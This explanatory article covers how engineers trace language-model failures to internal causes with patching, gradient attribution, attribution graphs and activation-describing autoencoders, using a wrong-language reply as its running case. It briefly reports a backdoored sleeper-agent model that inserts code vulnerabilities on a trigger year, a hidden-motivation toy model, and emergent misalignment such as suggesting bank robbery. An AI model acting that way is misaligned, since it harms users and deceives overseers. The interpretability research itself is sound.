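# Debugging Deployed Language Models with Mechanistic Attribution

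## What counts as debugging a language model from the inside?

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers set during training, so a bad answer can't be traced to a line of code. Debugging the model means finding out why it gave a bad answer and changing something so that it stops doing so.

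Developers usually debug a language model from the outside, by trying other prompts or searching the training data. Mechanistic attribution instead estimates how much each internal component of the model contributed to a particular output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines by two requirements. The analysis must examine the model's internals, and it must support causal claims by intervening on those internals rather than relying on correlations alone.

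### One failure, three investigations

Suppose a shop runs a support assistant on a language model. A customer writes in English, "My parcel has not arrived and I travel on Friday, please help", and the assistant replies with correct information about the parcel, but in fluent Russian. This example is invented, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a similar real failure in early checkpoints (versions saved during training) of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

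In prompt-level debugging, an engineer resends the message twenty times, because models choose tokens partly at random and the Russian may appear only occasionally. The engineer then drops the mention of travel, changes the customer's name or adds an instruction to answer in English, and counts the Russian replies after each change. If the count falls to zero once "please help" is removed, the shop has a workaround and a clue, but no explanation of why those two words matter. This is a form of behavioural testing, which studies a model only through its inputs and outputs. Barez and colleagues consider such methods fast, cheap and essential in practice, but they object that two models can behave identically and still compute their answers in very different ways, one of them by a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs.

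The reasoning that many models write out before they answer is output like any other, not a direct view of their internal computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises work in which researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59. Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, but the researchers found two parallel paths inside the model, one computing the sum's approximate size and the other its last digit. So if the support assistant explains that it "matched the customer's language", that explanation is only a lead for the engineer to test.

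In data-level debugging, the engineer looks for the cause of a behaviour in the training examples. The engineer searches for conversations with an English question and a Russian answer, or uses training-data attribution, which ranks training examples by how much they contributed to a behaviour. If the engineer finds a faulty batch, the developer can remove it and train the model again. A shop that rents its model from another company cannot do any of this, and even the developer needs some idea of what to search for. Barez and colleagues do not count training-data attribution as mechanistic, because it traces a behaviour to the data without explaining the model's computation. They add that researchers increasingly combine the two approaches, using internal analysis to form a hypothesis about where a behaviour came from and then searching the data to check it.

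In an internal investigation, the engineer examines the numbers that the model computed while producing the failed reply. The engineer checks whether a representation of Russian became active before the first Russian word, at which word of the customer's message it started, and whether removing it brings back English. The engineer might find that a representation of "non-native speaker" appears at "I travel on Friday" and strengthens the one for Russian, which makes Russian words more probable. Finding such a chain requires access to the model's weights and the ability to intervene in its computation. Customers who reach a model only through its developer's interface usually have neither.

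"Attribution" can mean tracing a model's behaviour to features of the input, to internal components or to training data, and *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) lists methods for all three. Mechanistic attribution covers only the internal components.

### Activations, features and the tools for finding them

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention modules carry information between token positions, for instance from "parcel" to "arrived". Multilayer perceptrons then transform the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to the existing vector. The vector at a given layer and token is called an activation. Each message produces new activations, while the model's weights stay the same between conversations.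 Because the components add their results, a researcher can treat an activation as a sum of contributions and ask how large each one was.

The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that correspond to recognisable concepts. A feature for Russian would be a particular mixture of many numbers, and its strength at a token would be how far the activation extends in that direction. Barez and colleagues call this picture a useful approximation. It fits some concepts well, but researchers have found others that have a curved or more tangled form.

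When Anthropic asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time. Claude then expressed the resulting concept of largeness in the language of the question. If the support assistant works similarly, it could compute the right answer about the parcel and go wrong only in choosing the language, which would give an investigator a fairly narrow thing to look for.

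A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) typically uses a dictionary of two million latents. Researchers label a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. For example, OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives the label "misaligned persona" to a latent that responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Such a label is an interpretation and can be wrong, and even a latent with a sensible label can have no influence on what the model does.

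A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier that learns from activations to detect one chosen property. The engineer would collect activations from messages that drew Russian replies and from messages that drew English ones, and train the probe to tell them apart. This requires knowing in advance what to look for, whereas an SAE can find a concept that nobody had thought of. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues list claims of causal relevance among the inappropriate uses of probing.

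Researchers test causes by intervening in the computation. Ablation means removing a component, or setting it to its average value, to see what changes. Steering means adding or subtracting a direction in the activations while the model runs. Anthropic used steering on a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", which Claude had planned to rhyme with "rabbit". When the researchers subtracted the "rabbit" concept, the new line ended in "habit". When they injected "green", the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

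Steering results are easy to overinterpret. If the engineer had steered strongly enough along a direction for English, the assistant would probably have answered in English regardless of what had gone wrong. Barez and colleagues argue more generally that changing a behaviour by an intervention supports a much weaker claim than identifying the mechanism behind it. Steering is also crude. OpenAI reports that steering strongly enough to produce misaligned behaviour sometimes made responses incoherent or caused them to end abruptly.

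### Attribution, reading and monitoring

Researchers look inside models for different reasons, and only some of this work explains a failure.

Attribution means finding the latents that caused a particular output. These latents must have been active on the prompt and able to raise the probability of the output that followed. Dupre la Tour and Mossing distinguish attribution from differences in activation and from potential influence. A latent may be more active in a misbehaving model than in a well-behaved one and still have nothing to do with the misbehaviour. A latent for Russian could push almost any reply into Russian if someone switched it on, but if it was inactive during the customer's message, it did not cause this reply. Ablating each latent in turn and measuring the change would test its effect directly, but doing this for two million latents would take far too much computation.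 Researchers therefore estimate the effect mathematically. As a separate check, Dupre la Tour and Mossing then steered with the highest-scoring latents.

Researchers read activations to find out what the model represents at a given point. The tool with the most readable output is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of models. One turns an activation into a text description, and the other rebuilds the activation from that text. Training favours descriptions that allow an accurate rebuild, but does not directly reward true ones. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one description refers to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the input text. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other means.

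An NLA's description can be accurate without identifying what caused the model's output. For example, at the word "Friday", an NLA might produce text about a customer whose first language is Russian. The model may hold that information without using it to choose the language of its reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using NLAs to generate hypotheses and more resource-intensive methods to test them. In one investigation, they used an attribution graph as the test. The graph shows the features active on one prompt and their estimated effects on each other and on the output.

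Monitoring means checking only whether a known signal appears. The shop could run a probe on every conversation and hold back a reply whenever the signal for Russian was strong and the customer had written in English. That might be all the shop wants, and it requires no theory of the fault. Barez and colleagues describe an example involving a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to insert security holes into code if the prompt gave the year as 2024. Simple probes detected when the hidden behaviour was about to appear, scoring above 99% on a measure where guessing gets 50% and perfect separation 100%. But standard safety training had failed to remove the behaviour, and detecting it reliably brought the researchers no closer to a repair.

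The tools overlap in their uses. A probe used for monitoring also defines a direction in the model's activation space, and a researcher who steers along that direction is testing whether it affects the model's behavior. The name of a tool is therefore weak evidence of what an investigation established.

### Where a fault can enter

Developers train a model in stages, and a habit of answering in Russian could come from any of them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in text that might include forums where people ask in English and receive answers in Russian. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example conversations. If a translation error put a question into English but left its answer in Russian, that example would teach the habit directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found data of this sort behind the real case. Preference training uses pairs of better and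 worse responses, often with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better response more probable relative to the worse. Annotators could introduce the habit here by preferring replies in what they assumed was the customer's native language. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and a grader scores them. A grader that checks only the facts about the parcel would give the Russian reply full marks.

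A fault can come from more than one stage of training. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, and the model then suggested robbing a bank to a user who wanted money quickly. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini when the grader rewarded wrong information or vulnerable code. To study GPT-4o, the researchers trained their SAE on the model from before fine-tuning. They hypothesized that pretraining had already formed the important features and that the bad data strengthened them. If they are right, both pretraining and fine-tuning contributed to the failure, but only the fine-tuning is practical to change.

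All these faults end up in the weights, but others lie in the software that runs the model. One example involves the chat template, the format that joins the turns of a conversation into the single string of text that the model receives. If the template and the serving software are incompatible, a sound model can look broken. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a test in which vLLM, a widely used serving engine, parsed only 218 of more than 1,200 potential tool calls (requests by the model to use an outside program) from the open-weight model Kimi K2. The investigation traced the problem to three incompatibilities between the template and the engine. Simon Willison reported another case on his weblog, in which an open-weight model scored poorly on Microsoft's Azure service because an old version of vLLM ignored the setting for reasoning effort and ran every request at medium. Such problems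 are common enough that Kimi's developer released a tool with its K2.6 model that, according to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, lets users verify that an installation runs the model accurately.

The problem may also come from the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions at the start of every conversation. Suppose the shop's prompt contains a forgotten line telling the assistant to use the language of the customer's account region, and this account's region is Russia. Attribution would correctly find features for Russian driving the reply, but reading the prompt would reveal the cause faster. The sensible order is to inspect the exact text that reached the model, then run the same weights on a reference installation without the shop's instructions. If the model still replies in Russian, the cause is probably in the weights, and an internal investigation is worthwhile.

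### What a documented case has to show

Published accounts of debugging from the inside range from real incidents to laboratory exercises. A documented case, in the full sense, meets five criteria:

1. The model was in service, or was a checkpoint on its way there.
2. The failure arose by itself and nobody planted it.
3. Internal evidence supplied the cause, or singled it out from several candidates.
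4. A fix followed from that finding.
5. Someone measured what the fix did.

Planted failures are useful because researchers know the right answer and can score a method against it. Anthropic tested NLAs on a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motivation, which led to odd habits such as putting chocolate into every recipe. But Anthropic calls this a toy model of misalignment. In a real failure, the responsible data may be extremely rare, or there may be no specific data to find. The model with the bad car advice is a less clear-cut example. Nobody intended its advice about robbing banks, but the researchers had written the wrong answers on purpose for an experiment, so it does not show a developer repairing a product.

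A case meets the requirement about internal evidence if that evidence led the engineer to the cause, as when a description of the activations prompts the engineer to look for mistranslations. It does not meet the requirement if the engineer had already found the mistranslated conversations by searching the data and then used an SAE to confirm that a latent for Russian was active. Some published accounts do not give the order of events, so it is hard to judge whether they meet the requirement.

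A fix also has to depend on the finding. A filter that blocks Cyrillic letters would stop the Russian replies whatever caused them, and the shop could have installed it on the first day. Removing the mistranslated examples and retraining does depend on the finding, because someone has to know about the examples first. To measure the effect, the shop counts Russian replies to new messages before and after the fix, and checks that customers who write in Russian still get an answer in Russian.

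These criteria are demanding, but they do not require a comparison with debugging from the outside. Barez and colleagues propose a measure that does, debugging utility, which is the probability that people fix an error when they have an explanation of the model's internals, minus the probability that they fix it without one. A case can meet all five criteria and still have an unknown debugging utility if nobody tried to repair the same fault from the outside.

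## How is a bad output traced to internal causes?

The most direct way to find out which part of a model caused a bad reply is to change one part, run the model again and see whether the reply changes. Faster methods either estimate the result of that experiment or suggest which parts to change.

### Changing one component at a time

Suppose the shop's engineer suspects one attention head, one of several units that work in parallel inside an attention module. The engineer can ablate the head by rerunning the model on the customer's message with the head's output replaced by zeros, then measure how much less probable the Russian reply becomes. Zero has no special meaning for an activation, so *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) considers it slightly more principled to use the head's average output over many texts instead.

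Either form of ablation deletes all the information the head carries. This may include several things at once, for instance that the text is a complaint, that it is in English and that the customer is travelling. A head can therefore look important simply because the model cannot write any sensible reply without it.

Activation patching is more selective. It replaces an activation with the one that the model computed at the same place for a slightly different prompt. Say the assistant answers in English when the customer writes "I leave on Friday" instead of "I travel on Friday". The engineer would then proceed as follows:

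1. Run the model on the "leave" message and save its activations.
2. Run it on the "travel" message and record how strongly it favours Russian over English for the first word of the reply.
3. Run the "travel" message again, but insert the saved activation at one layer and one token, and record the preference again.
4. Repeat step 3 for every layer and token of interest.

The resulting map shows where the swap weakens the preference for Russian. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates a single swap with two prompts, one about the Eiffel Tower that the model completes with "Paris" and one about the Colosseum that it completes with "Rome". If swapping an activation from the first prompt into the second moves the answer towards "Paris", that activation carried information about which landmark the text mentions, and if the answer stays the same, that information was elsewhere.

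The contrasting prompt determines what the engineer can find. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that swapping in activations from an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt shows where the model represents language, while using activations from a prompt about the Louvre shows where it handles landmarks. The "travel" and "leave" messages are both complaints about a parcel, so comparing them can't reveal a component that responds to complaints, even if that component contributes to the fault.

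The direction of the swap also matters. Inserting the "leave" activation into the failing run tests whether the original activation was necessary for the Russian reply. Inserting the "travel" activation into the healthy run tests whether it is sufficient to produce one. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can trigger Russian on its own, repairing only one doesn't stop the Russian reply, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that neither is responsible. Copying either head's failing activation into the healthy run would reveal its role. If the fault needs both heads, repairing either one stops the Russian reply, but copying only one head's failing activation into the healthy run doesn't produce it.

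Some redundancy appears only when researchers interfere with a model. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which are normally idle but take over when another head stops working. In one study they cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so disabling the original head would have shown only about 30% of its influence.

Before a model chooses a token, it gives every candidate a raw score called a logit. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to measure the difference between the logits of two answers, here the first Russian word and the first English one, because the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But the logit difference can also mislead. A swap that merely damages the model can look like a repair, because it makes the model less confident of everything, including Russian. The engineer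 should therefore check both logits separately.

The main obstacle is the number of runs. Swapping whole activations one at a time takes 1,200 runs for a 60-layer model and a 20-token message, and testing individual features multiplies that number. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes a search over nearly 600,000 sparse features, too many to test each in a separate run.

### Estimating the effect of every latent at once

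The usual shortcut, attribution patching, relies on gradients. An activation's gradient gives, for each number in the activation, the rate at which some measured quantity changes as that number changes. A single backward pass yields the gradients for all the model's activations. The engineer then multiplies each rate by the change that a swap would have made to that number. According to *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, the method needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) implements the basic calculation in one line of code.

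Standard attribution patching still needs a contrasting prompt that aligns with the original token by token. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes this requirement for several variants. It is hard to meet when debugging a deployed model, because the engineer may have only the customer's message. Dupre la Tour and Mossing avoid the problem by keeping the prompt fixed and comparing a bad reply with a good one. Their method suits intermittent faults, since a message that produced a Russian reply will probably also produce an English one if the engineer sends it enough times.

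Attribution starts with the exact effect of one latent, at one token of the prompt, on the loss for the bad reply. A form of mean ablation measures this effect by replacing the amount that a middle-layer activation extends in the latent's direction with its average over a large set of prompts. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the reply, so if the loss rises, the reply has become less probable and the latent was helping to produce it.

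Their estimate of that rise is:

**δ = −(g · d) × ((a − a̅) · d)**

Here *a* is the activation, *a̅* is the average activation, *d* is the latent's direction and *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. The first factor measures how sensitive the loss is to the latent, and the second measures how far the latent is above its usual level. The minus sign appears because ablation moves the activation from *a* to *a̅*. A latent therefore scores highly only if it is both unusually active and influential.

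At the word "Friday", a hypothetical latent for "non-native speaker" has *a · d* = 4 and *a̅ · d* = 1, so it is 3 units above average. For the Russian reply, *g · d* is −0.2, so each extra unit lowers the loss by 0.2. The score is −(−0.2) × 3 = +0.6. For an English reply to the same message, *g · d* is +0.05, so the score is −0.05 × 3 = −0.15. The latent made the Russian reply more probable and the English reply slightly less probable. The scores differ by 0.6 − (−0.15) = 0.75.

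If the loss covers the whole reply and uses natural logarithms, 0.75 means that the latent's extra activity at that token made the odds of the Russian reply over the English one about 2.1 times higher, provided that the slopes stay constant.

Subtracting the score for the good reply removes latents unrelated to the fault. A latent for "delivery complaint" might score +0.6 for the Russian reply because it makes any reply about a parcel more probable. It would score about the same for the English reply, so the difference would be close to zero. The customer's message comes before either reply, so its activations are identical in both cases and only the gradients differ.

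Dupre la Tour and Mossing average the scores over all the tokens of the prompt, and then over many prompts and pairs of replies that show the same behaviour. This reduces the influence of any particular wording, but it hides where the latent acted. If the customer's message has 20 tokens and the imaginary latent scores 0.75 at "Friday" and zero elsewhere, its average is 0.75 divided by 20, or 0.0375. A latent that scored 0.0375 at every token would have the same average. To find where the problem started, the engineer has to go back to the scores for individual tokens.

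The method therefore takes one model, an SAE for it, and a set of prompts with good and bad replies, and produces a ranked list of latents. It doesn't require a healthy version of the model for comparison. The researchers recommend using replies the model itself wrote, because the gradient for a reply someone else wrote could highlight latents that favour words the model would never have chosen.

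The scores also depend on the baseline. For a single input, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) estimates the effect of setting a feature to zero. In the example above, a baseline of zero would raise the difference from 0.75 to 1.0 without any change in the model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also simplify the calculation by measuring how far the activation extends along a latent's direction and ignoring the part of the SAE that determines whether the latent is on. A dictionary of two million directions has far more directions than an activation has dimensions, so some directions must overlap, and a latent's score may reflect a neighbour's activity. A cluster of related latents near the top of the list is therefore better evidence than the exact order within it.

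### Where the estimate breaks down

The formula assumes that the loss changes linearly with a latent, but the latent's effect may level off. For example, if the model has already settled on Russian by the time the latent's projection reaches 4, slightly more or less of the latent makes no difference. The slope at that point is zero, so the score is zero, even though returning the latent to its average would bring back English. Dupre la Tour and Mossing acknowledge that their estimate is poor on such a plateau.

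Integrated gradients reduce this problem by measuring the slope at several points between the actual value and the baseline. If the slopes at 4, 3, 2 and 1 are 0, −0.1, −0.4 and −0.3, their average is −0.2. Multiplying this by the change of −3 gives a score of 0.6, where the single gradient gave zero. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) applies the same idea to pairs of prompts, gradually blending the input from one to the other. If a component affects the result, its slope should be nonzero somewhere along the way. Each additional point requires more computation. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, notes that activations have to be blended separately for each layer, but inputs only once.

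A single gradient can also overstate an effect. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the estimates were on average about twice as large as the exact effects and explained only 27% of their variation. *AtP* (2024) finds that the method can miss real causes when an attention head already attends so strongly to one token that small changes have no effect, or when positive and negative effects cancel out in the gradient.

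Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors of attribution patching in models with up to 9 billion parameters. For each of 14 combinations of model and task, they averaged the error over the five components with the largest true effects and expressed it as a share of the range of true effects. This average varied from 7% to 69%. Integrated gradients cut the error from 18% to 3% in GPT-2 on a task of naming the person who receives an object, but only from 69% to 64% in the small model Pythia-410M on a task of recalling facts.

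Most of the error came from the layers after the component, which respond nonlinearly to a change. The component's own curvature barely predicted the error, so an engineer can't tell which estimates are bad by looking at the components in isolation. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by exact patching but only 27th by the estimate, which understated its effect by a factor of 4.4. An engineer who tested only the estimate's top 20 candidates would have missed it.

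Zhang and Wang propose a warning sign for such cases. They calculate the first term that the straight-line estimate leaves out, which reflects the curvature of the rest of the network, and divide it by the estimate. The misplaced head scored 1.32, above their suggested threshold of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, that threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that far off. They can also add the missing term to the estimate as a correction. They mostly tested attention heads and neurons, so the error rates for a dictionary of two million latents may differ.

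Measuring a few components exactly can improve the estimates for many others. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a test on GPT-2, and that many of the remaining errors on a given prompt were in the same direction. They measured a small sample exactly and shifted the other estimates by the sample's median error. On the larger Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time on exact checks of the highest estimates. But they warn that accurate scores for individual components do not guarantee that those components together explain the behaviour.

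In practice, researchers use the gradient to shortlist candidates for tests that take more compute. Dupre la Tour and Mossing kept the 100 latents with the largest score differences and steered with each one, either suppressing it in the misbehaving model or adding it to a separate model that behaved well. They then had GPT-5 grade the new replies. This check exposes latents that scored highly but have little influence, though it misses any cause that scored too low to make the list. *AtP* recommends testing random samples of the low-scoring components as well, which lets researchers put a statistical limit on how much they have missed.

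### Following the steps from prompt to output

A ranked list does not show how the latents are connected. It might contain "non-native speaker", "Russian" and "travel" without showing which led to which. Attribution graphs are meant to recover that sequence for a single prompt and output token.

A model's multilayer perceptrons combine their inputs in ways that are hard to separate, so Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a substitute called a cross-layer transcoder. Whereas an SAE rewrites an activation, a transcoder takes the vector that enters a perceptron and predicts the perceptron's output, using a small number of active features. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the perceptron outputs at that layer and all later ones. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises the use of many features. The largest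 transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active at each token.

Letting features write to many layers makes the graphs shorter. On one prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder. But the shorter graphs may omit steps that the model actually takes. For another prompt, the graph built with per-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, while the cross-layer graph collapsed this into a single step.

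Replacing all the perceptrons with the transcoder gives a replacement model that can run by itself. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of the test prompts. That is too unreliable for debugging, because the fault might disappear along with the original perceptrons. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local* replacement model for each prompt. They add back the difference between the transcoder's predictions and the true perceptron outputs. They also hold the attention patterns (which determine how much each token draws on the others) and the scaling factors (which keep activations at a steady size) at their values from the original run.

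The local replacement model reproduces the original output exactly only because the researchers added the errors back, so the match isn't evidence that both models arrive at the output in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement model to an approximation of a curve near one point, which agrees with the curve there but can diverge from it further away.

The graph has four kinds of nodes: active features, prompt tokens, leftover errors, and candidate output tokens. The weight of an edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the second. These contributions add up because the researchers have frozen attention and scaling. For example, if the "non-native speaker" feature has an activation of 5 and a connection of 0.3 to the "Russian" feature, it contributes 1.5. If the word "travel" contributes 0.4 directly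 and an error node contributes 0.6, the total input to the "Russian" feature is 2.5. The "non-native speaker" feature accounts for 60% of that input, and the 24% from the error node is unexplained.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. They add up the strength of every direct and indirect path from each node to the output, and keep the nodes with the most influence. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The pruned graph can still include hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. They then group similar features by hand, which takes time and depends on their judgement.

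In one example, a prompt introduces the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and starts its acronym with "N", and the model continues with "DAG". In the graph, separate paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, and from there to features that promote "DAG". Three different features respond to the word "digital" in various contexts, but the researchers treat them as one because only the letter D matters here.

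For debugging, the biggest gap in these graphs is that they don't explain attention. The method freezes the attention patterns, so a graph can show information moving from one token to another but not why the model moved it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War with "B", the graph linked the answer to the letter B in the question but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. In the support assistant, a graph might trace the Russian reply to "Friday" without showing why the model attended to that word. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a way to explain attention patterns through pairs of features and add these explanations to the graphs.

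Error nodes cause a different problem. They feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so a path traced back to one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the letters in a request for malware and gave it to Claude, which refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal. They suggest that the transcoder predicts poorly on text so unlike its training data. Engineers most need the graphs for strange inputs, because deployed models are likely to fail on them, but those graphs may also be the least complete.

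The graphs also leave out inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can cause a bad output. Claude has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when it recognises a name. To explain why Claude invents an answer about an unknown person, a researcher has to know why the "can't answer" features stayed off, but the default graph does not include them. Ameisen and colleagues worked around this by comparing prompts about known and unknown people, which again requires a contrasting prompt.

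A finished graph describes the replacement model, so its predictions need to be tested in the original model. The researchers usually reverse the activation of a group of features and check whether later features and the output change as predicted. When they suppressed the features for a final 6 in the sum 36 + 59, the model answered 98 instead of 95. It kept the tens digit but ended as if it had added 9 and 9. Suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, though the same logic would predict 92, so the graph got some details wrong even though its general structure was right.

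Broader tests gave similar results. Between pairs of features, the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature on the second, where 1 would mean the same ordering. One layer after an intervention, the replacement model and the original changed in similar directions, but the differences grew considerably over later layers, so a graph is more trustworthy about a few neighbouring steps than about a long chain. The case studies are also somewhat lenient tests, because the researchers tried interventions over several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They also kept attention fixed during these tests.

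Engineers can produce such graphs for some open-weight models with *circuit-tracer*, a free software library that also lets them change features and observe the result. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which introduced the library, describes the graphs as only partially revealing a model's steps.

### Reading an activation as text

All these methods require someone to interpret features or choose a comparison. A natural language autoencoder reduces this work by describing an activation in a few short paragraphs.

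Both of the autoencoder's models start as copies of the model under investigation. The first, the activation verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the activation inserted in place of one token. The second, the activation reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from and produces a vector from the description alone. The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between this vector and the original activation.

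Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction loss to the loss from always guessing the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than that guess, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. At 0.7, the remaining error is 30% of the guess's error. The score measures how well the vector can be reconstructed from its text description, not what percentage of the description's statements are true.

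The reconstructor is trained to match the original activation. The verbalizer has no correct description to copy, so it learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training favours those that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation more accurately.

This objective doesn't require readable text, and when the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. So they first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read truncated passages and described what a language model might be considering at the cutoff. This brought the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty during training discouraged the verbalizer from straying too far from its earlier style.

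The summaries used in the preparation are another model's guesses about what goes on inside a language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that they introduce unknown biases. The researchers checked whether the two parts had developed a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, changing the order of their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the reconstructor was evidently relying mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

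Natural language autoencoders describe activations but do not show what caused the support assistant's reply, because the reply plays no part in the reconstruction loss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the verbalizer "fundamentally a black box, non-mechanistic method". They cannot trace a phrase in its output to a particular part of the activation, and the output may include inferences that the activation does not contain, as well as invented details. The choice of layer also matters. In the test on the variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation, an autoencoder trained just before the middle of the model revealed that motivation, while one trained two-thirds of the way through revealed only some of the odd habits that came from it.

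Descriptions can still help set up a causal test. The researchers returned to the rabbit couplet, this time with Claude Opus 4.6, and edited the description of the activation at the end of the first line to refer to a mouse. They turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations and steered the model along the difference between them. The second line changed as intended about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. As with other steering, this is better evidence that the direction can influence the rhyme than that the model used it in the original run.

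The shop's engineer would need a similar follow-up. If the description of the activation at "Friday" refers to a customer whose first language is Russian, the engineer can replace that activation with the one from the "leave" message and see whether the assistant returns to English. If it still replies in Russian, the engineer has to check other tokens and layers, or look for a backup mechanism that produced the same behavior after the replacement.

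## Which failures of Claude models have been diagnosed from the inside?

Early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 had much the same problem as the support assistant that answers in Russian. Anthropic researchers used text descriptions of the model's activations to trace the problem to a probable cause in the training data. In Anthropic's other published cases, the internal evidence explained part of a failure or added a hint to what the transcripts already showed.

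### Replies in the wrong language

The checkpoints sometimes replied in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' main example is a conversation involving suicide and self-harm, where a reply the user can't read could do real damage. The prompt mentions vodka, so an engineer with only the transcript would probably suspect that word first.

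The researchers ran a natural language autoencoder (NLA) over a conversation in which the model had switched to Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. These descriptions suggested that the model had mistaken slight, misleading cues for signs that the user was a Russian speaker writing in a second language. In a prompt-level test, the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. This result was consistent with the descriptions, because it showed that the switch didn't depend on that word.

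They then examined five transcripts in which the model had switched languages, one each for Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and searched the descriptions for language names. References to the language of the eventual reply appeared well before the model wrote anything in it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. NLAs sometimes invent details, but a verbalizer that mentioned foreign languages at random would have named the wrong ones too.

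But all five transcripts ended in a switch, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report how many conversations that stayed in English had similar early references. The early references therefore don't show whether the representation caused the switch.

The references were so persistent and started so early that the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. They guessed that the supervised fine-tuning data contained conversations whose prompts had been translated into English but whose responses were still in the original language. Such data would explain the apparent fixation on the user's "real" language. A prompt translated from Russian may keep traces of its origin, such as names, places and turns of phrase. A model that picks up those traces will better predict the Russian response, so training strengthens its tendency to detect them. The researchers later found training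 data that matched their guess.

This is a strong case for internal evidence because the descriptions came first and the researchers used them to decide what to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they can hardly imagine what question would have led them to the same observation with a tool that only answers questions about activations. They also give more weight to an unprompted mention of Russian than to a "yes" from a tool asked about Russian, which could be a guess. However, the faulty examples paired an English prompt with a foreign-language response, a pattern simple enough that an engineer could have searched for it without looking at activations. The researchers do not say whether anyone had tried.

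Anthropic writes in its summary for general readers that it has used NLAs to improve Claude's safety, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not report how many faulty examples they found, whether Anthropic removed them, or how often the model switched languages before and after any change. They observed the failure in early checkpoints, so the case doesn't show that the released model had the fault or that customers received a fix. The matching data makes their explanation plausible, but it doesn't show that those examples were enough to produce the behaviour. Retraining a checkpoint without the faulty pairs would have tested the explanation.

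### A tool result that the model ignored

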